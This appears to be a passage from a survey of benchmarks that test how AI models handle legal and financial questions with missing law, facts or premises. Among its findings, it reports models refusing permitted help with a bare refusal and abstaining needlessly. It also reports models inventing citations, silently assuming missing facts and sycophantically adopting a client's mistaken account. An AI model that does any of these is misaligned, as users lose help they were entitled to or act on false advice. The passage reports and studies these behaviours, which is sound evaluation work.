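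| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 62.1% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 56.5% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 50.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no correct one. Jev did so least often, at 30%, but it also abstained on 26% of the items that did have a correct holding. Jev and GPT-6 Luna are within two points of each other in accuracy on the altered questions, although Luna picks a wrong holding more than twice as often when none is correct and abstains about a ninth as often when one is.

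Jev's wrong-pick rate overstates its advantage over Gemini 3.8 Flash because it excludes cases where a model chooses the wrong holding when the right one is on the list. Demir's figures imply that Jev made this error on about 460 items and Gemini on about 360. Adding these to the wrong picks gives roughly 960 wrong citations for Jev and 1,000 for Gemini, out of 5,314 items. Jev's total is only slightly lower, and it abstained unnecessarily about 950 times, compared with about 150 for Gemini. The comparison would favour Jev more if the right authority were missing from more than 31% of items.

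A decision model adds an adjustable threshold. A user can set it to abstain when the probability of "none" exceeds 20%, for example, and lower that figure to make it more cautious. Across the four decision models, this probability separated items with and without a correct holding with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89. pplx-decider had the highest AUROC despite a wrong-pick rate of 56.5%, so its probabilities were informative but it abstained too rarely by default. At Gemini's false-abstention rate of 4.2%, none of the four recognised as many items without a correct holding as Gemini did. pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of them and Gemini 62.2%, though Gemini cost about 55 times as much.

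Generative models could also have a threshold if they stated their confidence. In a pilot on 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna to do this. Its average confidence in its wrong picks was 91%, and its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models. When Demir treated every answer below 90% confidence as an abstention, Luna's wrong picks fell to about the level he got by letting a decision model veto its answers. But finding the right cut-off requires labelled examples, and the main study didn't collect confidence scores.

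How cautious a model is also depends on its training. Demir trained one copy of Qwen3-8B to reproduce Jev's probabilities and another on the correct answers, using 10,000 items for each. The first copy behaved like Jev, with 31.2% wrong picks and 24.6% false abstentions. The second made somewhat more wrong picks (38.1%) but far fewer false abstentions (7.2%). It was also more accurate than Jev, so a small model trained on the right examples can learn to use "none" sensibly.

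The test covers only one way for authority to be missing. In practice, a case may exist but no longer be good law, or come from the wrong jurisdiction. The model can also see from every altered item that "none" is a possible answer, a hint ordinary users rarely give. On the other hand, a model that can reply only with a letter cannot explain its doubts.

### What a wrong citation costs

Because a wrong citation is usually worse than an unnecessary review, Demir scores each way of using the models by

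$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{unnecessary reviews},$$

where $k$ is the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. A review is unnecessary if the correct holding was on the list all along.

On the 3,720 items he kept for this comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone made 18.4 wrong citations and 3.0 unnecessary reviews per 100 items. Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option and sent everything else to a person. Wrong citations fell to 9.4 and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7, while the share of correct results barely changed. The two policies cost the same when

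$$18.4k + 3.0 = 9.4k + 12.7, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \frac{9.7}{9.0} \approx 1.08.$$

| Value of $k$ | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

Requiring two models to agree is the better policy if a wrong citation is more than about 1.08 times as bad as an unnecessary review. Few lawyers would put this ratio, $k$, that low, since courts fine people for false citations. The second model added only about 1% to the running cost. A cheaper pair, GLM 5.3 Flash with pplx-decider, made 12.8 wrong citations per 100 items, fewer than Gemini alone, at about a ninth of Gemini's price.

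The rule undercounts review work. When the models disagree on an item with no correct holding, Demir counts the result as correct because a person should look at it. A firm would still have to review those items, so its total would exceed 12.7 per 100. The break-even value also depends on the 31% share of missing holdings. If the right authority were nearly always on the list, requiring agreement would probably prevent fewer wrong citations and send more good answers to review, so $k$ would have to be higher to justify it.

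The cost rule gives the same confidence threshold as the penalties of Kalai and colleagues, with $k$ as the penalty. If the right holding is missing whenever the model's choice is wrong, the model should answer rather than send the item to review when its chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. The threshold is 50% for $k = 1$, 83% for $k = 5$ and 91% for $k = 10$. At $k = 10$, the best policy for most of Demir's pairs sent more than half of all items to review and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

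### Withholding part of the law

CaseHOLD removes the answer from the list of options. Two Korean benchmarks keep all the options but remove some of the law needed to choose between them. This is closer to what happens when a research tool finds the general statute but not the regulation that contains the detail.

For *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions on fire-safety law with the help of GPT-4o. Answering each one requires two provisions, the first of which refers to the second for a detail. One question concerns "windowless" floors, on which usable openings total at most a thirtieth of the floor area. The fire-safety decree leaves the method of measuring floor area to a decree under the Building Act, which uses the centrelines of the walls. Chae and colleagues discarded 1,076 draft questions that a reader could answer from the first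 provision alone.

Five models were tested under three conditions, and abstention means something different in each. With *full context*, the model is given both provisions, so abstaining is an error. With *partial context*, it is given only the first, and "cannot be determined" is the only answer that receives credit. With *no context*, it is given neither, but abstaining receives no credit because this condition tests recall of the law.

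With both provisions, the models scored between 79% and 86%. With only the first, GPT-4o correctly abstained on 72% of the questions, and the other four models did so on 43% to 54%. HyperClovaX-14B, a Korean model, fell from 84% to 43%. Further training on legal texts made the Qwen3 models more accurate with full context or none, but less likely to abstain with partial context. A law firm that tunes a model on legal documents could therefore raise its test scores while making it less likely to abstain when a rule is missing.

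Chae and colleagues describe the failures with partial context as hallucinations, but some of these answers may have been correct. GPT-4o answered 67% of the questions correctly with no documents. If it chooses the centreline rule based on its training data when the second provision is missing, it gives the right law but gets no mark. This is still a failure to follow instructions, because the instruction was to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. It is less dangerous than inventing a rule, but the accuracy score is the same for both.

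*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) tests whether models can identify which statute is missing, which requires more than abstaining. Its 279 questions on missing law come from 22 real consultations at the Korea Legal Aid Corporation. The model receives a client's question and some statutory provisions, and must pick the additional statute needed to answer it or say that none is needed. The *sufficient* condition includes all the necessary provisions, and the *partial* condition omits some. The *insufficient* condition includes only provisions that courts tend to cite in similar disputes but that do not decide this one. The wrong options are hard to rule out because Jung and colleagues looked for statutes that appear in the same judgments as the right one but lead to the opposite conclusion.

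| Model | Sufficient | Insufficient | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5% | 75.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3% | 75.6% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100% | 72.1% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 32.7% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 87.8% | 71.5% | 65.4% |

For GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B, more reasoning lowered accuracy in the partial condition. Jung and colleagues suspect that the models fill the gap from memory instead of noticing it. To test this, they put unrelated Chinese legal questions and answers before the prompt, since earlier work suggested that added context makes models rely less on memory. This raised GPT-5's accuracy in the partial condition by up to 4.4% at low reasoning, while random strings made almost no difference.

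The table also fits a simpler explanation, which is that reasoning may have changed how readily the models report that something is missing without making them any worse at detecting it. The settings that did worse in the partial condition did much better in the sufficient one. Without reasoning, Qwen3-30B reported a gap in most of the questions that had none. With reasoning, it classified the law as complete much more often, which was right in the sufficient condition and wrong in the partial one. Its accuracy on all 279 questions rose from 67.7% to 72.0%. The questions are based on only 22 consultations, so both explanations need more evidence.

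### Contracts that do not mention the point

ContractNLI, another older dataset, includes cases where a contract doesn't address a point. It pairs confidentiality agreements with statements such as "Receiving Party may create a copy of some Confidential Information in some circumstances." The model decides whether the agreement supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. "Not mentioned" is a finding about the document, so it isn't quite an abstention. But a model that tends to give a definite answer will make the same kind of error here as on CaseHOLD, and report a permission or prohibition that the parties never agreed to.

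In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 93 contracts, with one statement about each contract. They put each statement to each model twelve times, using four versions of the request. On the 42 statements that the contracts did not mention, Jev was right 59.5% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 73.4%, GPT-5.6 Terra 74.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 84.9%. On the 13 that the contracts contradicted, Jev did best with 92.3% and Sonnet did worst with 66.0%. Jev, the most cautious model in Demir's study, was therefore the least likely of the four to recognise when a contract did not mention something. The versions differed slightly and the samples are small, but a model's caution on one legal task may be a poor guide to its caution on another.

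Many of the errors were persistent. Jev gave the same wrong answer all twelve times for 17 of the 93 statements, and in 13 of those cases the contract did not mention the point. Measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers would miss these errors. Asking again did not help much either. When Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three answers, the models' accuracy changed by between −1.0 and +0.4 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Demir halved Gemini's wrong citations by asking a different model and sending disagreements to a person. The two results are not directly comparable, because Demir's policy can withhold an answer, while a majority vote is meant to produce one. Still, a second model is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes.

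### Research questions with free-text answers

Lawyers usually ask a research tool an open question and get paragraphs with citations back. Grading these answers requires people who can look up the law, and the question may not offer a "none of these" option. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 200 legal queries, put them to three commercial research tools and GPT-4, and checked the answers by hand. They published their plan in advance so that they could not adjust the questions to fit the results. The commercial tools search a legal database and give the documents they find to a language model to write the answer.

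The marking has three categories. A *hallucinated* answer contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a point. An *incomplete* answer does not address the question or lacks proper citations for its factual claims. An *accurate* answer is neither hallucinated nor incomplete. These categories are more informative than right or wrong because they distinguish a tool that refuses to answer from one that makes up a rule.

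| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 18% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 25% | about 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | over 60% | about 17% | over 40% |

The last column is calculated from the others, and it changes the ranking. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about equally often overall. But Practical Law gave far fewer complete answers, and over 40% of those were hallucinated, about the same share as for Westlaw. Its many incomplete answers lowered its overall hallucination rate, but the complete ones were still unreliable.

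"Incomplete" differs from abstention in Demir's sense because it groups refusals with correct answers that lack a citation, and it doesn't separate justified refusals from unnecessary ones. Sometimes the right response is to say that what the user asks about does not exist. In a trial before the main study, a question assumed that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. She had joined the decision, but Practical Law's tool accepted the mistake and added more false information about the case.

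These tools date from 2024, and it would be natural to expect newer models to invent less. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested this by giving 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, which dates from late 2025. They looked up the more than 8,000 citations that resulted. A citation counted as invented if no such case exists or if the reference belongs to a case with a different name. For example, one answer cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, where the actual case is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

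Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase. If each citation carried the same independent risk, the chance that a document with ten citations contained at least one invented case would be about 12% at the lower rate and 49% at the higher one. Newer models also cite more cases per document, which increases the risk further.

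Citing more obscure cases seems unlikely to fully explain why GPT-5.1 does worse, since the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest invention rates. The invention rate is also only a lower bound on the rate of wrong citations, because it does not count real cases that fail to support the point. It does not measure abstention directly either. A model could lower its rate by citing only famous cases, and a document would not be penalized for leaving out a necessary authority.

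Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI tools can catch bad citations, a task where false alarms pose a problem similar to false abstention. GPT-5, checking excerpts from legal briefs with search tools, found 84% of the errors the researchers had planted, but only 41% of the passages it flagged contained one. Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided, which is reasonable because a case missing from the database may still exist.

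## Legal questions that leave out decisive facts

The Korean tests above withhold part of the law, but ordinary users are more likely to leave out facts, often because they don't know which ones matter. Suppose someone writes, "I slipped on a wet floor fourteen months ago and broke my wrist. Can I still sue?" The answer is probably no in Tennessee, where the usual time limit for a personal injury claim is one year, and probably yes in New York, where it is three. But if a city owns the New York building, the injured person normally had to serve a notice of claim within 90 days of the fall, and has only a year and 90 days to sue. Someone who served the notice has about a month left, while someone who didn't would need a court's permission to serve it late.

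A good answer identifies the missing facts and explains why they matter. It can then ask for them or give advice that covers the possibilities, such as "In New York you normally have three years, but if a public body owned the building you may have only weeks, so find out now who owned it." Conditional advice is useful even if the user never writes back.

A bare refusal does not meet this standard. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes a question from a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. The tenant doesn't say where they live. The reply "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" meets the paper's criterion for caution but fails another because it doesn't tell the tenant what to do next.

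The problem is most serious for people without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that they may omit a fact because they don't understand its importance. The paper also cites research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at abstaining, even in subjects the training covered.

### InsufficiencyBench

*InsufficiencyBench* (Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a legal question leaves out decisive facts. It has 58 complete questions and 144 deficient variants. Practising attorneys annotated the questions, which cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. Given a deficient question, a model should recognise that something material is missing, identify it, and avoid a premature conclusion. The complete questions are *matched controls*, which check that the model answers directly when it has everything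 it needs.

Vincent and colleagues sort the missing elements into eight categories and three structures, which they call *switch*, *gating* and *fatal prerequisite*. The wet-floor question seems to contain all three structures. The state acts as a switch because it determines the time limit. Ownership of the building acts as a gate because the notice rule applies only if the owner is a public body. The notice looks like a fatal prerequisite because a claim against the city can fail without it, however badly the person was hurt.

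How a model should answer depends on which kind of fact is missing. If the fact determines which rule applies, the model can set out the alternatives when there are only a few. If the rule varies across fifty states, it would do better to ask which state applies. If the missing fact could defeat the claim entirely, the answer should open with a warning, because the rest of it may be irrelevant.

The main score, F2, combines two quantities. *Recall* ($R$) is the share of the missing facts that the model names. *Precision* ($P$) is the share of the facts it names that really are missing and material. The formula is

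$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

The weighting is easier to see in counts. If the model names $h$ of the missing facts, overlooks $m$ and adds $e$ unnecessary ones, then

$$F_2 = \frac{5h}{5h + 4m + e}.$$

Overlooking a gap therefore counts four times as much as flagging one unnecessarily, whereas the more common F1 score weights the two errors equally. Here is how three replies to the wet-floor question would score on both measures, if the missing facts are the state, the owner and the notice.

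| Reply | Recall | Precision | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names all three, plus three irrelevant facts | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Names the state and the owner only | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Names the state only | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The second reply scores higher on F1, and the first scores higher on F2. F2's ranking makes sense for legal advice, because an unnecessary question takes the client a few seconds to answer, while an overlooked notice requirement can make them lose the claim. But F2 also gives only a small penalty to a model that lists every gap it can think of.

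*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on the models Thomson Reuters has trained, probably describes the same test, because it also has 144 deficient legal questions and three people worked on both papers. Each question lacks one to six elements, and an AI judge marks the answers.

None of the ten leading models that Vincent and colleagues tested got an F2 above 0.46. A model would score 0.46 on a question if it named 46% of the missing facts and 46% of the facts it named were really missing. The median recall was 0.44, so a typical model overlooked more than half of the missing facts. Some models hedged indiscriminately, while others invented the missing facts and answered without telling the user what they had assumed. No model both qualified its answers to the questions with missing facts and answered the complete ones directly.

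Silent assumptions are probably more dangerous than needless caveats, because the user cannot see them. "You have three years to sue" reads the same whether the model was told that the fall happened in New York or assumed it. A user who gets needless caveats at least knows that something is unsettled.

The scores depend on the attorneys' lists of missing facts. If a model correctly identifies a missing fact that the attorneys did not list, its precision still falls. F2 reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it.

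### How often people leave out decisive facts

The gaps in InsufficiencyBench are deliberate. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how often people leave gaps when describing a dispute in their own words. They recruited 16 undergraduates, half of them law majors, and gave them 50 Chinese civil judgments. Each judgment depended on two points of dispute, and legal experts had marked the facts that decided them. The students read the claims and facts of a case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to an imaginary legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff.

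The students without legal training included 68.1% of the decisive facts and the law majors 86.6%, though their messages were of similar length. The students without legal training left out at least one decisive fact in 44% of their messages, and the law majors did so in 21%. Knowing some law seems to help people pick out what matters. But real clients have lived through their disputes and don't have to memorise them in two minutes, so they may remember more. They may also leave things out for reasons the experiment could not reproduce, such as embarrassment.

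Zhang, Li and colleagues then gave the incomplete messages to three models and had an AI judge sort the replies into four types.

| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the information is inadequate | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| General advice that covers different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| General advice that ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
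| Predicts the verdict outright | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The first row alone understates how well the models did, because advice that sets out what follows from each possibility is also a reasonable response. Together, the first two rows account for 32% to 41% of replies. About three in five replies still either ignored the missing facts or predicted the outcome regardless of them.

One message was based on the case of a farmer whose neighbour had taken 500 bundles of cornstalks from his field. The two had earlier signed a document after police mediated a quarrel over sheep. The message left out the document's terms, which might have given the neighbour the cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 told the farmer that he could "absolutely sue" for his loss of 4,500 yuan and advised him to take his papers to the court. In another case, a divorced man claimed half of a house registered to his ex-wife and her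 sister. GPT-5.4 replied that it could not assess his share without knowing who had paid for what, and listed the payments it needed details of.

### Grading the questions a model asks

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model asks the right questions, but no client answers them. Its 850 tasks in Chinese law include 60 consultations. Legal experts adapted the tasks from published judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases, and deliberately made the clients' stories vague, emotional or incomplete. For example, a client may say he was "defrauded" when the facts point to illegal fundraising, which is a separate offence.

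The model reads the story and writes a reply that includes the questions it would ask the client. A rubric, or list of criteria with points attached, covers the decisive facts that the story leaves out. The model earns points by asking about these facts, and its score is the share of available points it earns. The formula has no separate deduction for irrelevant questions, so the model risks little by asking many questions.

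GPT-5.2 scored highest on the consultations, at 79.6%, while GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 47.9%. An AI judge graded the models, and its scores correlated at 0.86 with those of three experts on a sample they also graded. Shi and colleagues found that in the weaker answers, models often failed to connect events to their legal consequences, and some models' questions drifted from the core of the dispute.

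The stories resemble what a lawyer might hear at the start of a first meeting. The test ends at that point, so it can't measure whether a model would understand the client's answers or what it would do if the client replied "I'm not sure."

### Questions that a simulated client answers

LexPilot's main benchmark also includes the replies and checks whether they lead to a better conclusion. It uses 432 Chinese civil judgments, twelve for each of 36 common types of claim. For each judgment, a language model wrote two conversations between a client and a lawyer, both with the same number of turns. One includes the facts that decided the dispute, and the other omits them. Two legal experts wrote sample conversations to guide the wording. They then checked every pair against the judgment, adding facts missing from the complete version and deleting decisive facts from the incomplete one.

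A model first has to decide whether a conversation contains enough information. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising complete and incomplete conversations. A coin toss would score about 0.50, and always answering "incomplete" would score 0.33. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.72. The prompt favoured asking questions, on the grounds that an unnecessary question does less harm than a premature verdict.

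In the second task the model must ask something, so the test measures the quality of its questions separately from its willingness to ask. A model succeeds if at least one question in two rounds concerns the point of dispute and can be answered from the facts in the judgment. Even by this lenient standard, Claude Opus 5, again the best model, failed in 26% of conversations. LegalOne-8B, a small Chinese legal model, was better than all five open general-purpose models at detecting gaps but worse than most of the general models at asking about those gaps. Models asked the fewest useful questions when the point of dispute was about an amount of money.

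Finally, the model can question a simulated client for up to three rounds before predicting whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims. The client is another language model that has access to the key facts. Its instructions are to answer only what the model asks and to admit uncertainty when the facts do not contain the answer.

The score, quadratic weighted kappa, measures agreement with the court, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than confusing either with "partly supported". In a separate experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues prepared conversations in which the model's questions either recovered the decisive facts or missed them.

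| Information available to the model | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete conversation only | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Plus prepared questions that miss the decisive facts | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |
| Plus the model's own questions to the client | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.428 |
| Plus prepared questions that recover the decisive facts | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
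| Complete conversation | 0.646 | 0.623 | 0.592 |

Asking questions improved the scores of all three models, but closed only 26% to 40% of the gap between their scores with the incomplete and the complete conversation. Across all ten models in the study, scores after questioning were on average 24% lower than with the complete conversation, and two of the ten scored slightly lower after asking than before.

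The second row of the table is the most useful for benchmark designers because it shows that models did worse after asking irrelevant questions than after asking none. The irrelevant answers may have distracted them, or asking may have made them more willing to commit to a firm verdict. Either way, the number of questions a model asks would be a poor measure of how well it handles missing facts.

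Even with the complete conversation, the best model scored only 0.646, so much of the gap below a perfect score of 1 reflects the difficulty of predicting what a court will decide rather than a failure to ask good questions.

The disputes and verdicts are real, but models wrote the conversations, and each conversation omits only facts that bear on the central dispute. The client also cooperates and has the key facts, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. A real client may have lost the contract, or may not want to mention the document they signed.

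### Clients who believe something that isn't so

A client can also get a fact wrong. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is built around this problem. Twenty-five legal experts prepared two versions of the facts from 461 court opinions, 264 Chinese and 197 from US federal courts. The *client-belief view* is what the party claimed or thought, in everyday language. The *court-record view* is what the court found, with notes on where the client's belief is incomplete in law or evidence. The two views conflict in 3,800 of the 5,532 pairs of facts (69%).

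A language model plays the client and answers only from the client's beliefs. The model under test acts as the lawyer and can send the client up to ten questions or messages before submitting a memo analysing the case. A panel of AI judges compares both views with the conversation and the memo. The experts checked that the undisputed facts would give a lawyer who asked good questions grounds to doubt each mistaken belief.

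There are five basic scores. *Fact Coverage* measures how many of the relevant facts the model collected, whether or not it understood them correctly. *Inquiry* measures how many of the follow-up questions on the experts' list the model asked. *Fact Resolution* gives credit when the memo preserves a correct fact, corrects a mistaken one or treats an unproven one with suitable caution. *Issue Resolution* measures whether the memo addresses the legal points needed to settle the matter. *Fidelity* measures whether the conversation supports the memo's claims. The headline score, Resolution, is the average of Fact Resolution and Issue Resolution.

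| Model | Fact Coverage | Inquiry | Fact Resolution | Issue Resolution | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.934 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.884 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.268 |

GPT-5.5 came first among 26 models with a Resolution of 0.562. This score averages partial credit for facts and legal points across all the cases, so it is not the share of consultations the model handled correctly. Newer models have since appeared, and they may score higher.

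Grok 4.1 Fast collected nearly as many facts as GPT-5.5 but made much less use of them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues interpret high Fact Coverage with low Fact Resolution as *sycophancy*, meaning the model adopts the client's account and builds a legal argument on it without testing it. In one dispute about performance pay, the client believed his employer had underpaid him. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions, scoring 0.950 for Fact Coverage and 1.000 for Fidelity. But in its memo it followed the client's theory without first checking whether any contract or company policy entitled him to the bonus. It scored 0.100 for Fact Resolution and 0 for Issue Resolution.

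This example shows why Fidelity can mislead. The memo was faithful to the client's account, but the problem was in that account. A benchmark that had only the client's version could have rated the memo highly.

The pattern does not prove deference, because a model that did not know when a bonus counts as wages would make the same mistake. A test could separate the two explanations by attributing the same mistaken belief to the client's opponent. If the model then questioned the belief, ignorance of the law could not explain the original mistake.

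The simulated client holds the same beliefs in each of four styles. A *cooperative* client volunteers information, a *dependent* one defers to the lawyer and is unsure what matters, a *withdrawn* one says little, and an *adversarial* one challenges the lawyer. Models did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones, while adversarial clients caused much less trouble. When Kimi-K2.6 asked one withdrawn client whether a photograph published online identified a child, it got evasive answers. It treated the photograph as identifiable anyway and wrote up a stronger case than its evidence supported. A reluctant client can therefore lead to the same unstated assumptions that Vincent and colleagues found with incomplete questions.

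The simulation works fairly well as designed. People who read extracts from the conversations identified the client's intended style 97% of the time, and legal experts agreed with the AI judges on 95.5% of 422 rubric decisions. But the lawyer cannot ask to see documents, which is how real lawyers often discover that a client is mistaken. The simulated clients also keep one style throughout, whereas a real client may talk freely until the conversation reaches something painful.

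Ten turns may be too few as well. *LeCoDe* (2025), an earlier Chinese benchmark that also uses simulated clients, draws on 3,696 legal consultations that average about 30 turns each (110,008 in total). Even if each speaker's turns are counted separately, that is about fifteen exchanges per consultation.

### One reply or a conversation

A test that ends after one reply is inexpensive to run, easy to repeat and similar to the way many people use a chatbot, asking once and acting on the answer. With matched controls, it can also show whether a model asks for information it doesn't need. It doesn't measure whether the model would make good use of the answers to its questions. LexPilot and DLawBench measure that directly, but their results depend on a second model that simulates the client, and an unhelpful simulated answer can make a good question look useless.

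Single-reply tests can unfairly penalise a model that asks one question at a time. Many clients would find this easier than a questionnaire, and LexPilot's prompt requires it to avoid overwhelming the client. Suppose a model responds to the wet-floor question by asking only "Which state did this happen in?" and would then ask about the building's owner and the notice. It would identify every gap within three turns, but its first reply alone gets an F2 of 0.38 (the last row of the earlier table), which is below the best score on InsufficiencyBench.

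This could explain part of the low recall on InsufficiencyBench, but not why some models answered under invented assumptions. A model that has just told the user "yes, you can sue" gives no sign that it was about to ask a question. In LexPilot's first experiment, between 34% and 41% of replies predicted the verdict outright, and a user could reasonably have stopped reading there. When LexPilot allowed models three rounds of questions, they recovered less than half of what they had lost through the missing facts. An extra turn would make the scores fairer but would probably not fix most of these failures.

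Conversation tests have a bias in the other direction, because they present asking as an option. In DLawBench, the model chooses at every turn between questioning the client and submitting the memo. LexPilot's second task requires the model to ask a question. Demir's "none of these" option gave a similar hint. A good result on these tests shows that a model can ask when the test prompts it to. The replies to LexPilot's incomplete messages are better evidence of what users get by default.

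A designer could reduce both biases by giving the model the question with no hint that anything is missing, and continuing the conversation only if the model asks for more information. A model that asks one question at a time could then finish asking, while one that answers immediately would be graded on that answer.

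## Financial questions with missing premises or several correct readings

Many financial questions have numerical answers, so benchmark designers can calculate the correct figure for each possible meaning of an ambiguous question and see which figure the model's answer matches. The legal tests above needed attorneys or court judgments to establish what was missing.

Like a legal question, a financial one can lack a premise or have several correct readings. Nobody can say how much depreciation a company should record on a machine, for example, without knowing which depreciation method it uses. By contrast, Meta's operating income for 2023 has more than one correct value. It was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps division, which includes Facebook and Instagram. (The division earned more than the company because the rest of Meta made a loss.)

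Benchmarks need to grade questions with missing premises differently from questions with several correct readings. If a premise is missing, any definite answer is a guess, and the model should say what is missing. If there are several readings, each figure is correct for its own reading, and the mistake is to give one without saying which reading it uses.

### Removing a premise from an exam question

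Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RealFin*, collected 1,178 exam-style questions, in English from study material for financial analysts and in Chinese from study material for accountants. Two annotators then removed something that the answer depended on, which produced another 842 questions. They removed four kinds of premise:

- assumptions about the economy, such as the level of interest rates
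- the method that connects the inputs to the answer, such as a valuation model
- limits in a contract, such as the conditions of a loan
- the rulebook that applies, such as US or international accounting standards

A complete question has premises that together imply one conclusion:

$$(P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge \dots \wedge P_n) \Rightarrow C.$$

After a necessary premise is removed, there must be at least two consistent ways to fill the gap, and they must lead to different conclusions. The question must also still read naturally.

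The test has three versions. *Original* questions are complete. *Revised* questions lack a premise, but the options are still definite answers and the answer key still contains the original answer. The third version uses the revised question but replaces the original answer with "none of the above", which becomes the correct choice.

One original question concerns a five-year government bond whose yield is expected to fall by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points) over six months. The revised version leaves out the size of the fall and asks for it, with 10, 20, 25 and 30 basis points as options. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 with 85% confidence. When "none of the above" replaced 25, the model wrote that it could not answer the question but then chose 20.

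The table shows accuracy for the five general-purpose models.

| Model | English: original | English: revised | English: none of the above | Chinese: original | Chinese: revised | Chinese: none of the above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 80.6% | 89.0% | 68.2% | 80.8% | 68.5% | 30.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 84.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.8% | 89.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 80.5% | 37.4% |
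| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.6% | 86.3% | 56.9% | 81.1% | 80.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 78.4% | 88.8% | 59.9% | 76.3% | 92.0% | 44.9% |

All five models scored higher on the revised English questions than on the originals, and three of the five did so in Chinese. As Dai and colleagues explain in an appendix, the score measures how often a model's assumption happens to match the answer key, so a higher score does not mean that a model handled missing premises well. The revised questions offer no way to abstain, and a model that recognised every gap and refused to choose would score zero. In their abstract, Dai and colleagues nevertheless report consistent drops in performance when conditions are missing, which is true of the none-of-the-above questions but not of most results on the revised ones.

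Some revised questions may also be easier, or not really defective. One sample asks which characteristic a partnership needs for pass-through taxation, and the answer (tax at the level of the individual partners only) follows from the definition. Another asks which fact is needed to calculate a consumption tax, which is a complete question about a missing premise. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, went from 10.5% on the original Chinese questions to 84.6% on the revised ones. The format might explain a jump that large, but removing information can't plausibly do so. The original Chinese question among the samples has three correct options to select, while the revised one has only one.

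Dai and colleagues attribute GPT-5.1-mini's fall on the Chinese questions to the language, arguing that the meaning of Chinese words depends more on context. The other models' results give this little support, and the questions in the two languages come from different exams.

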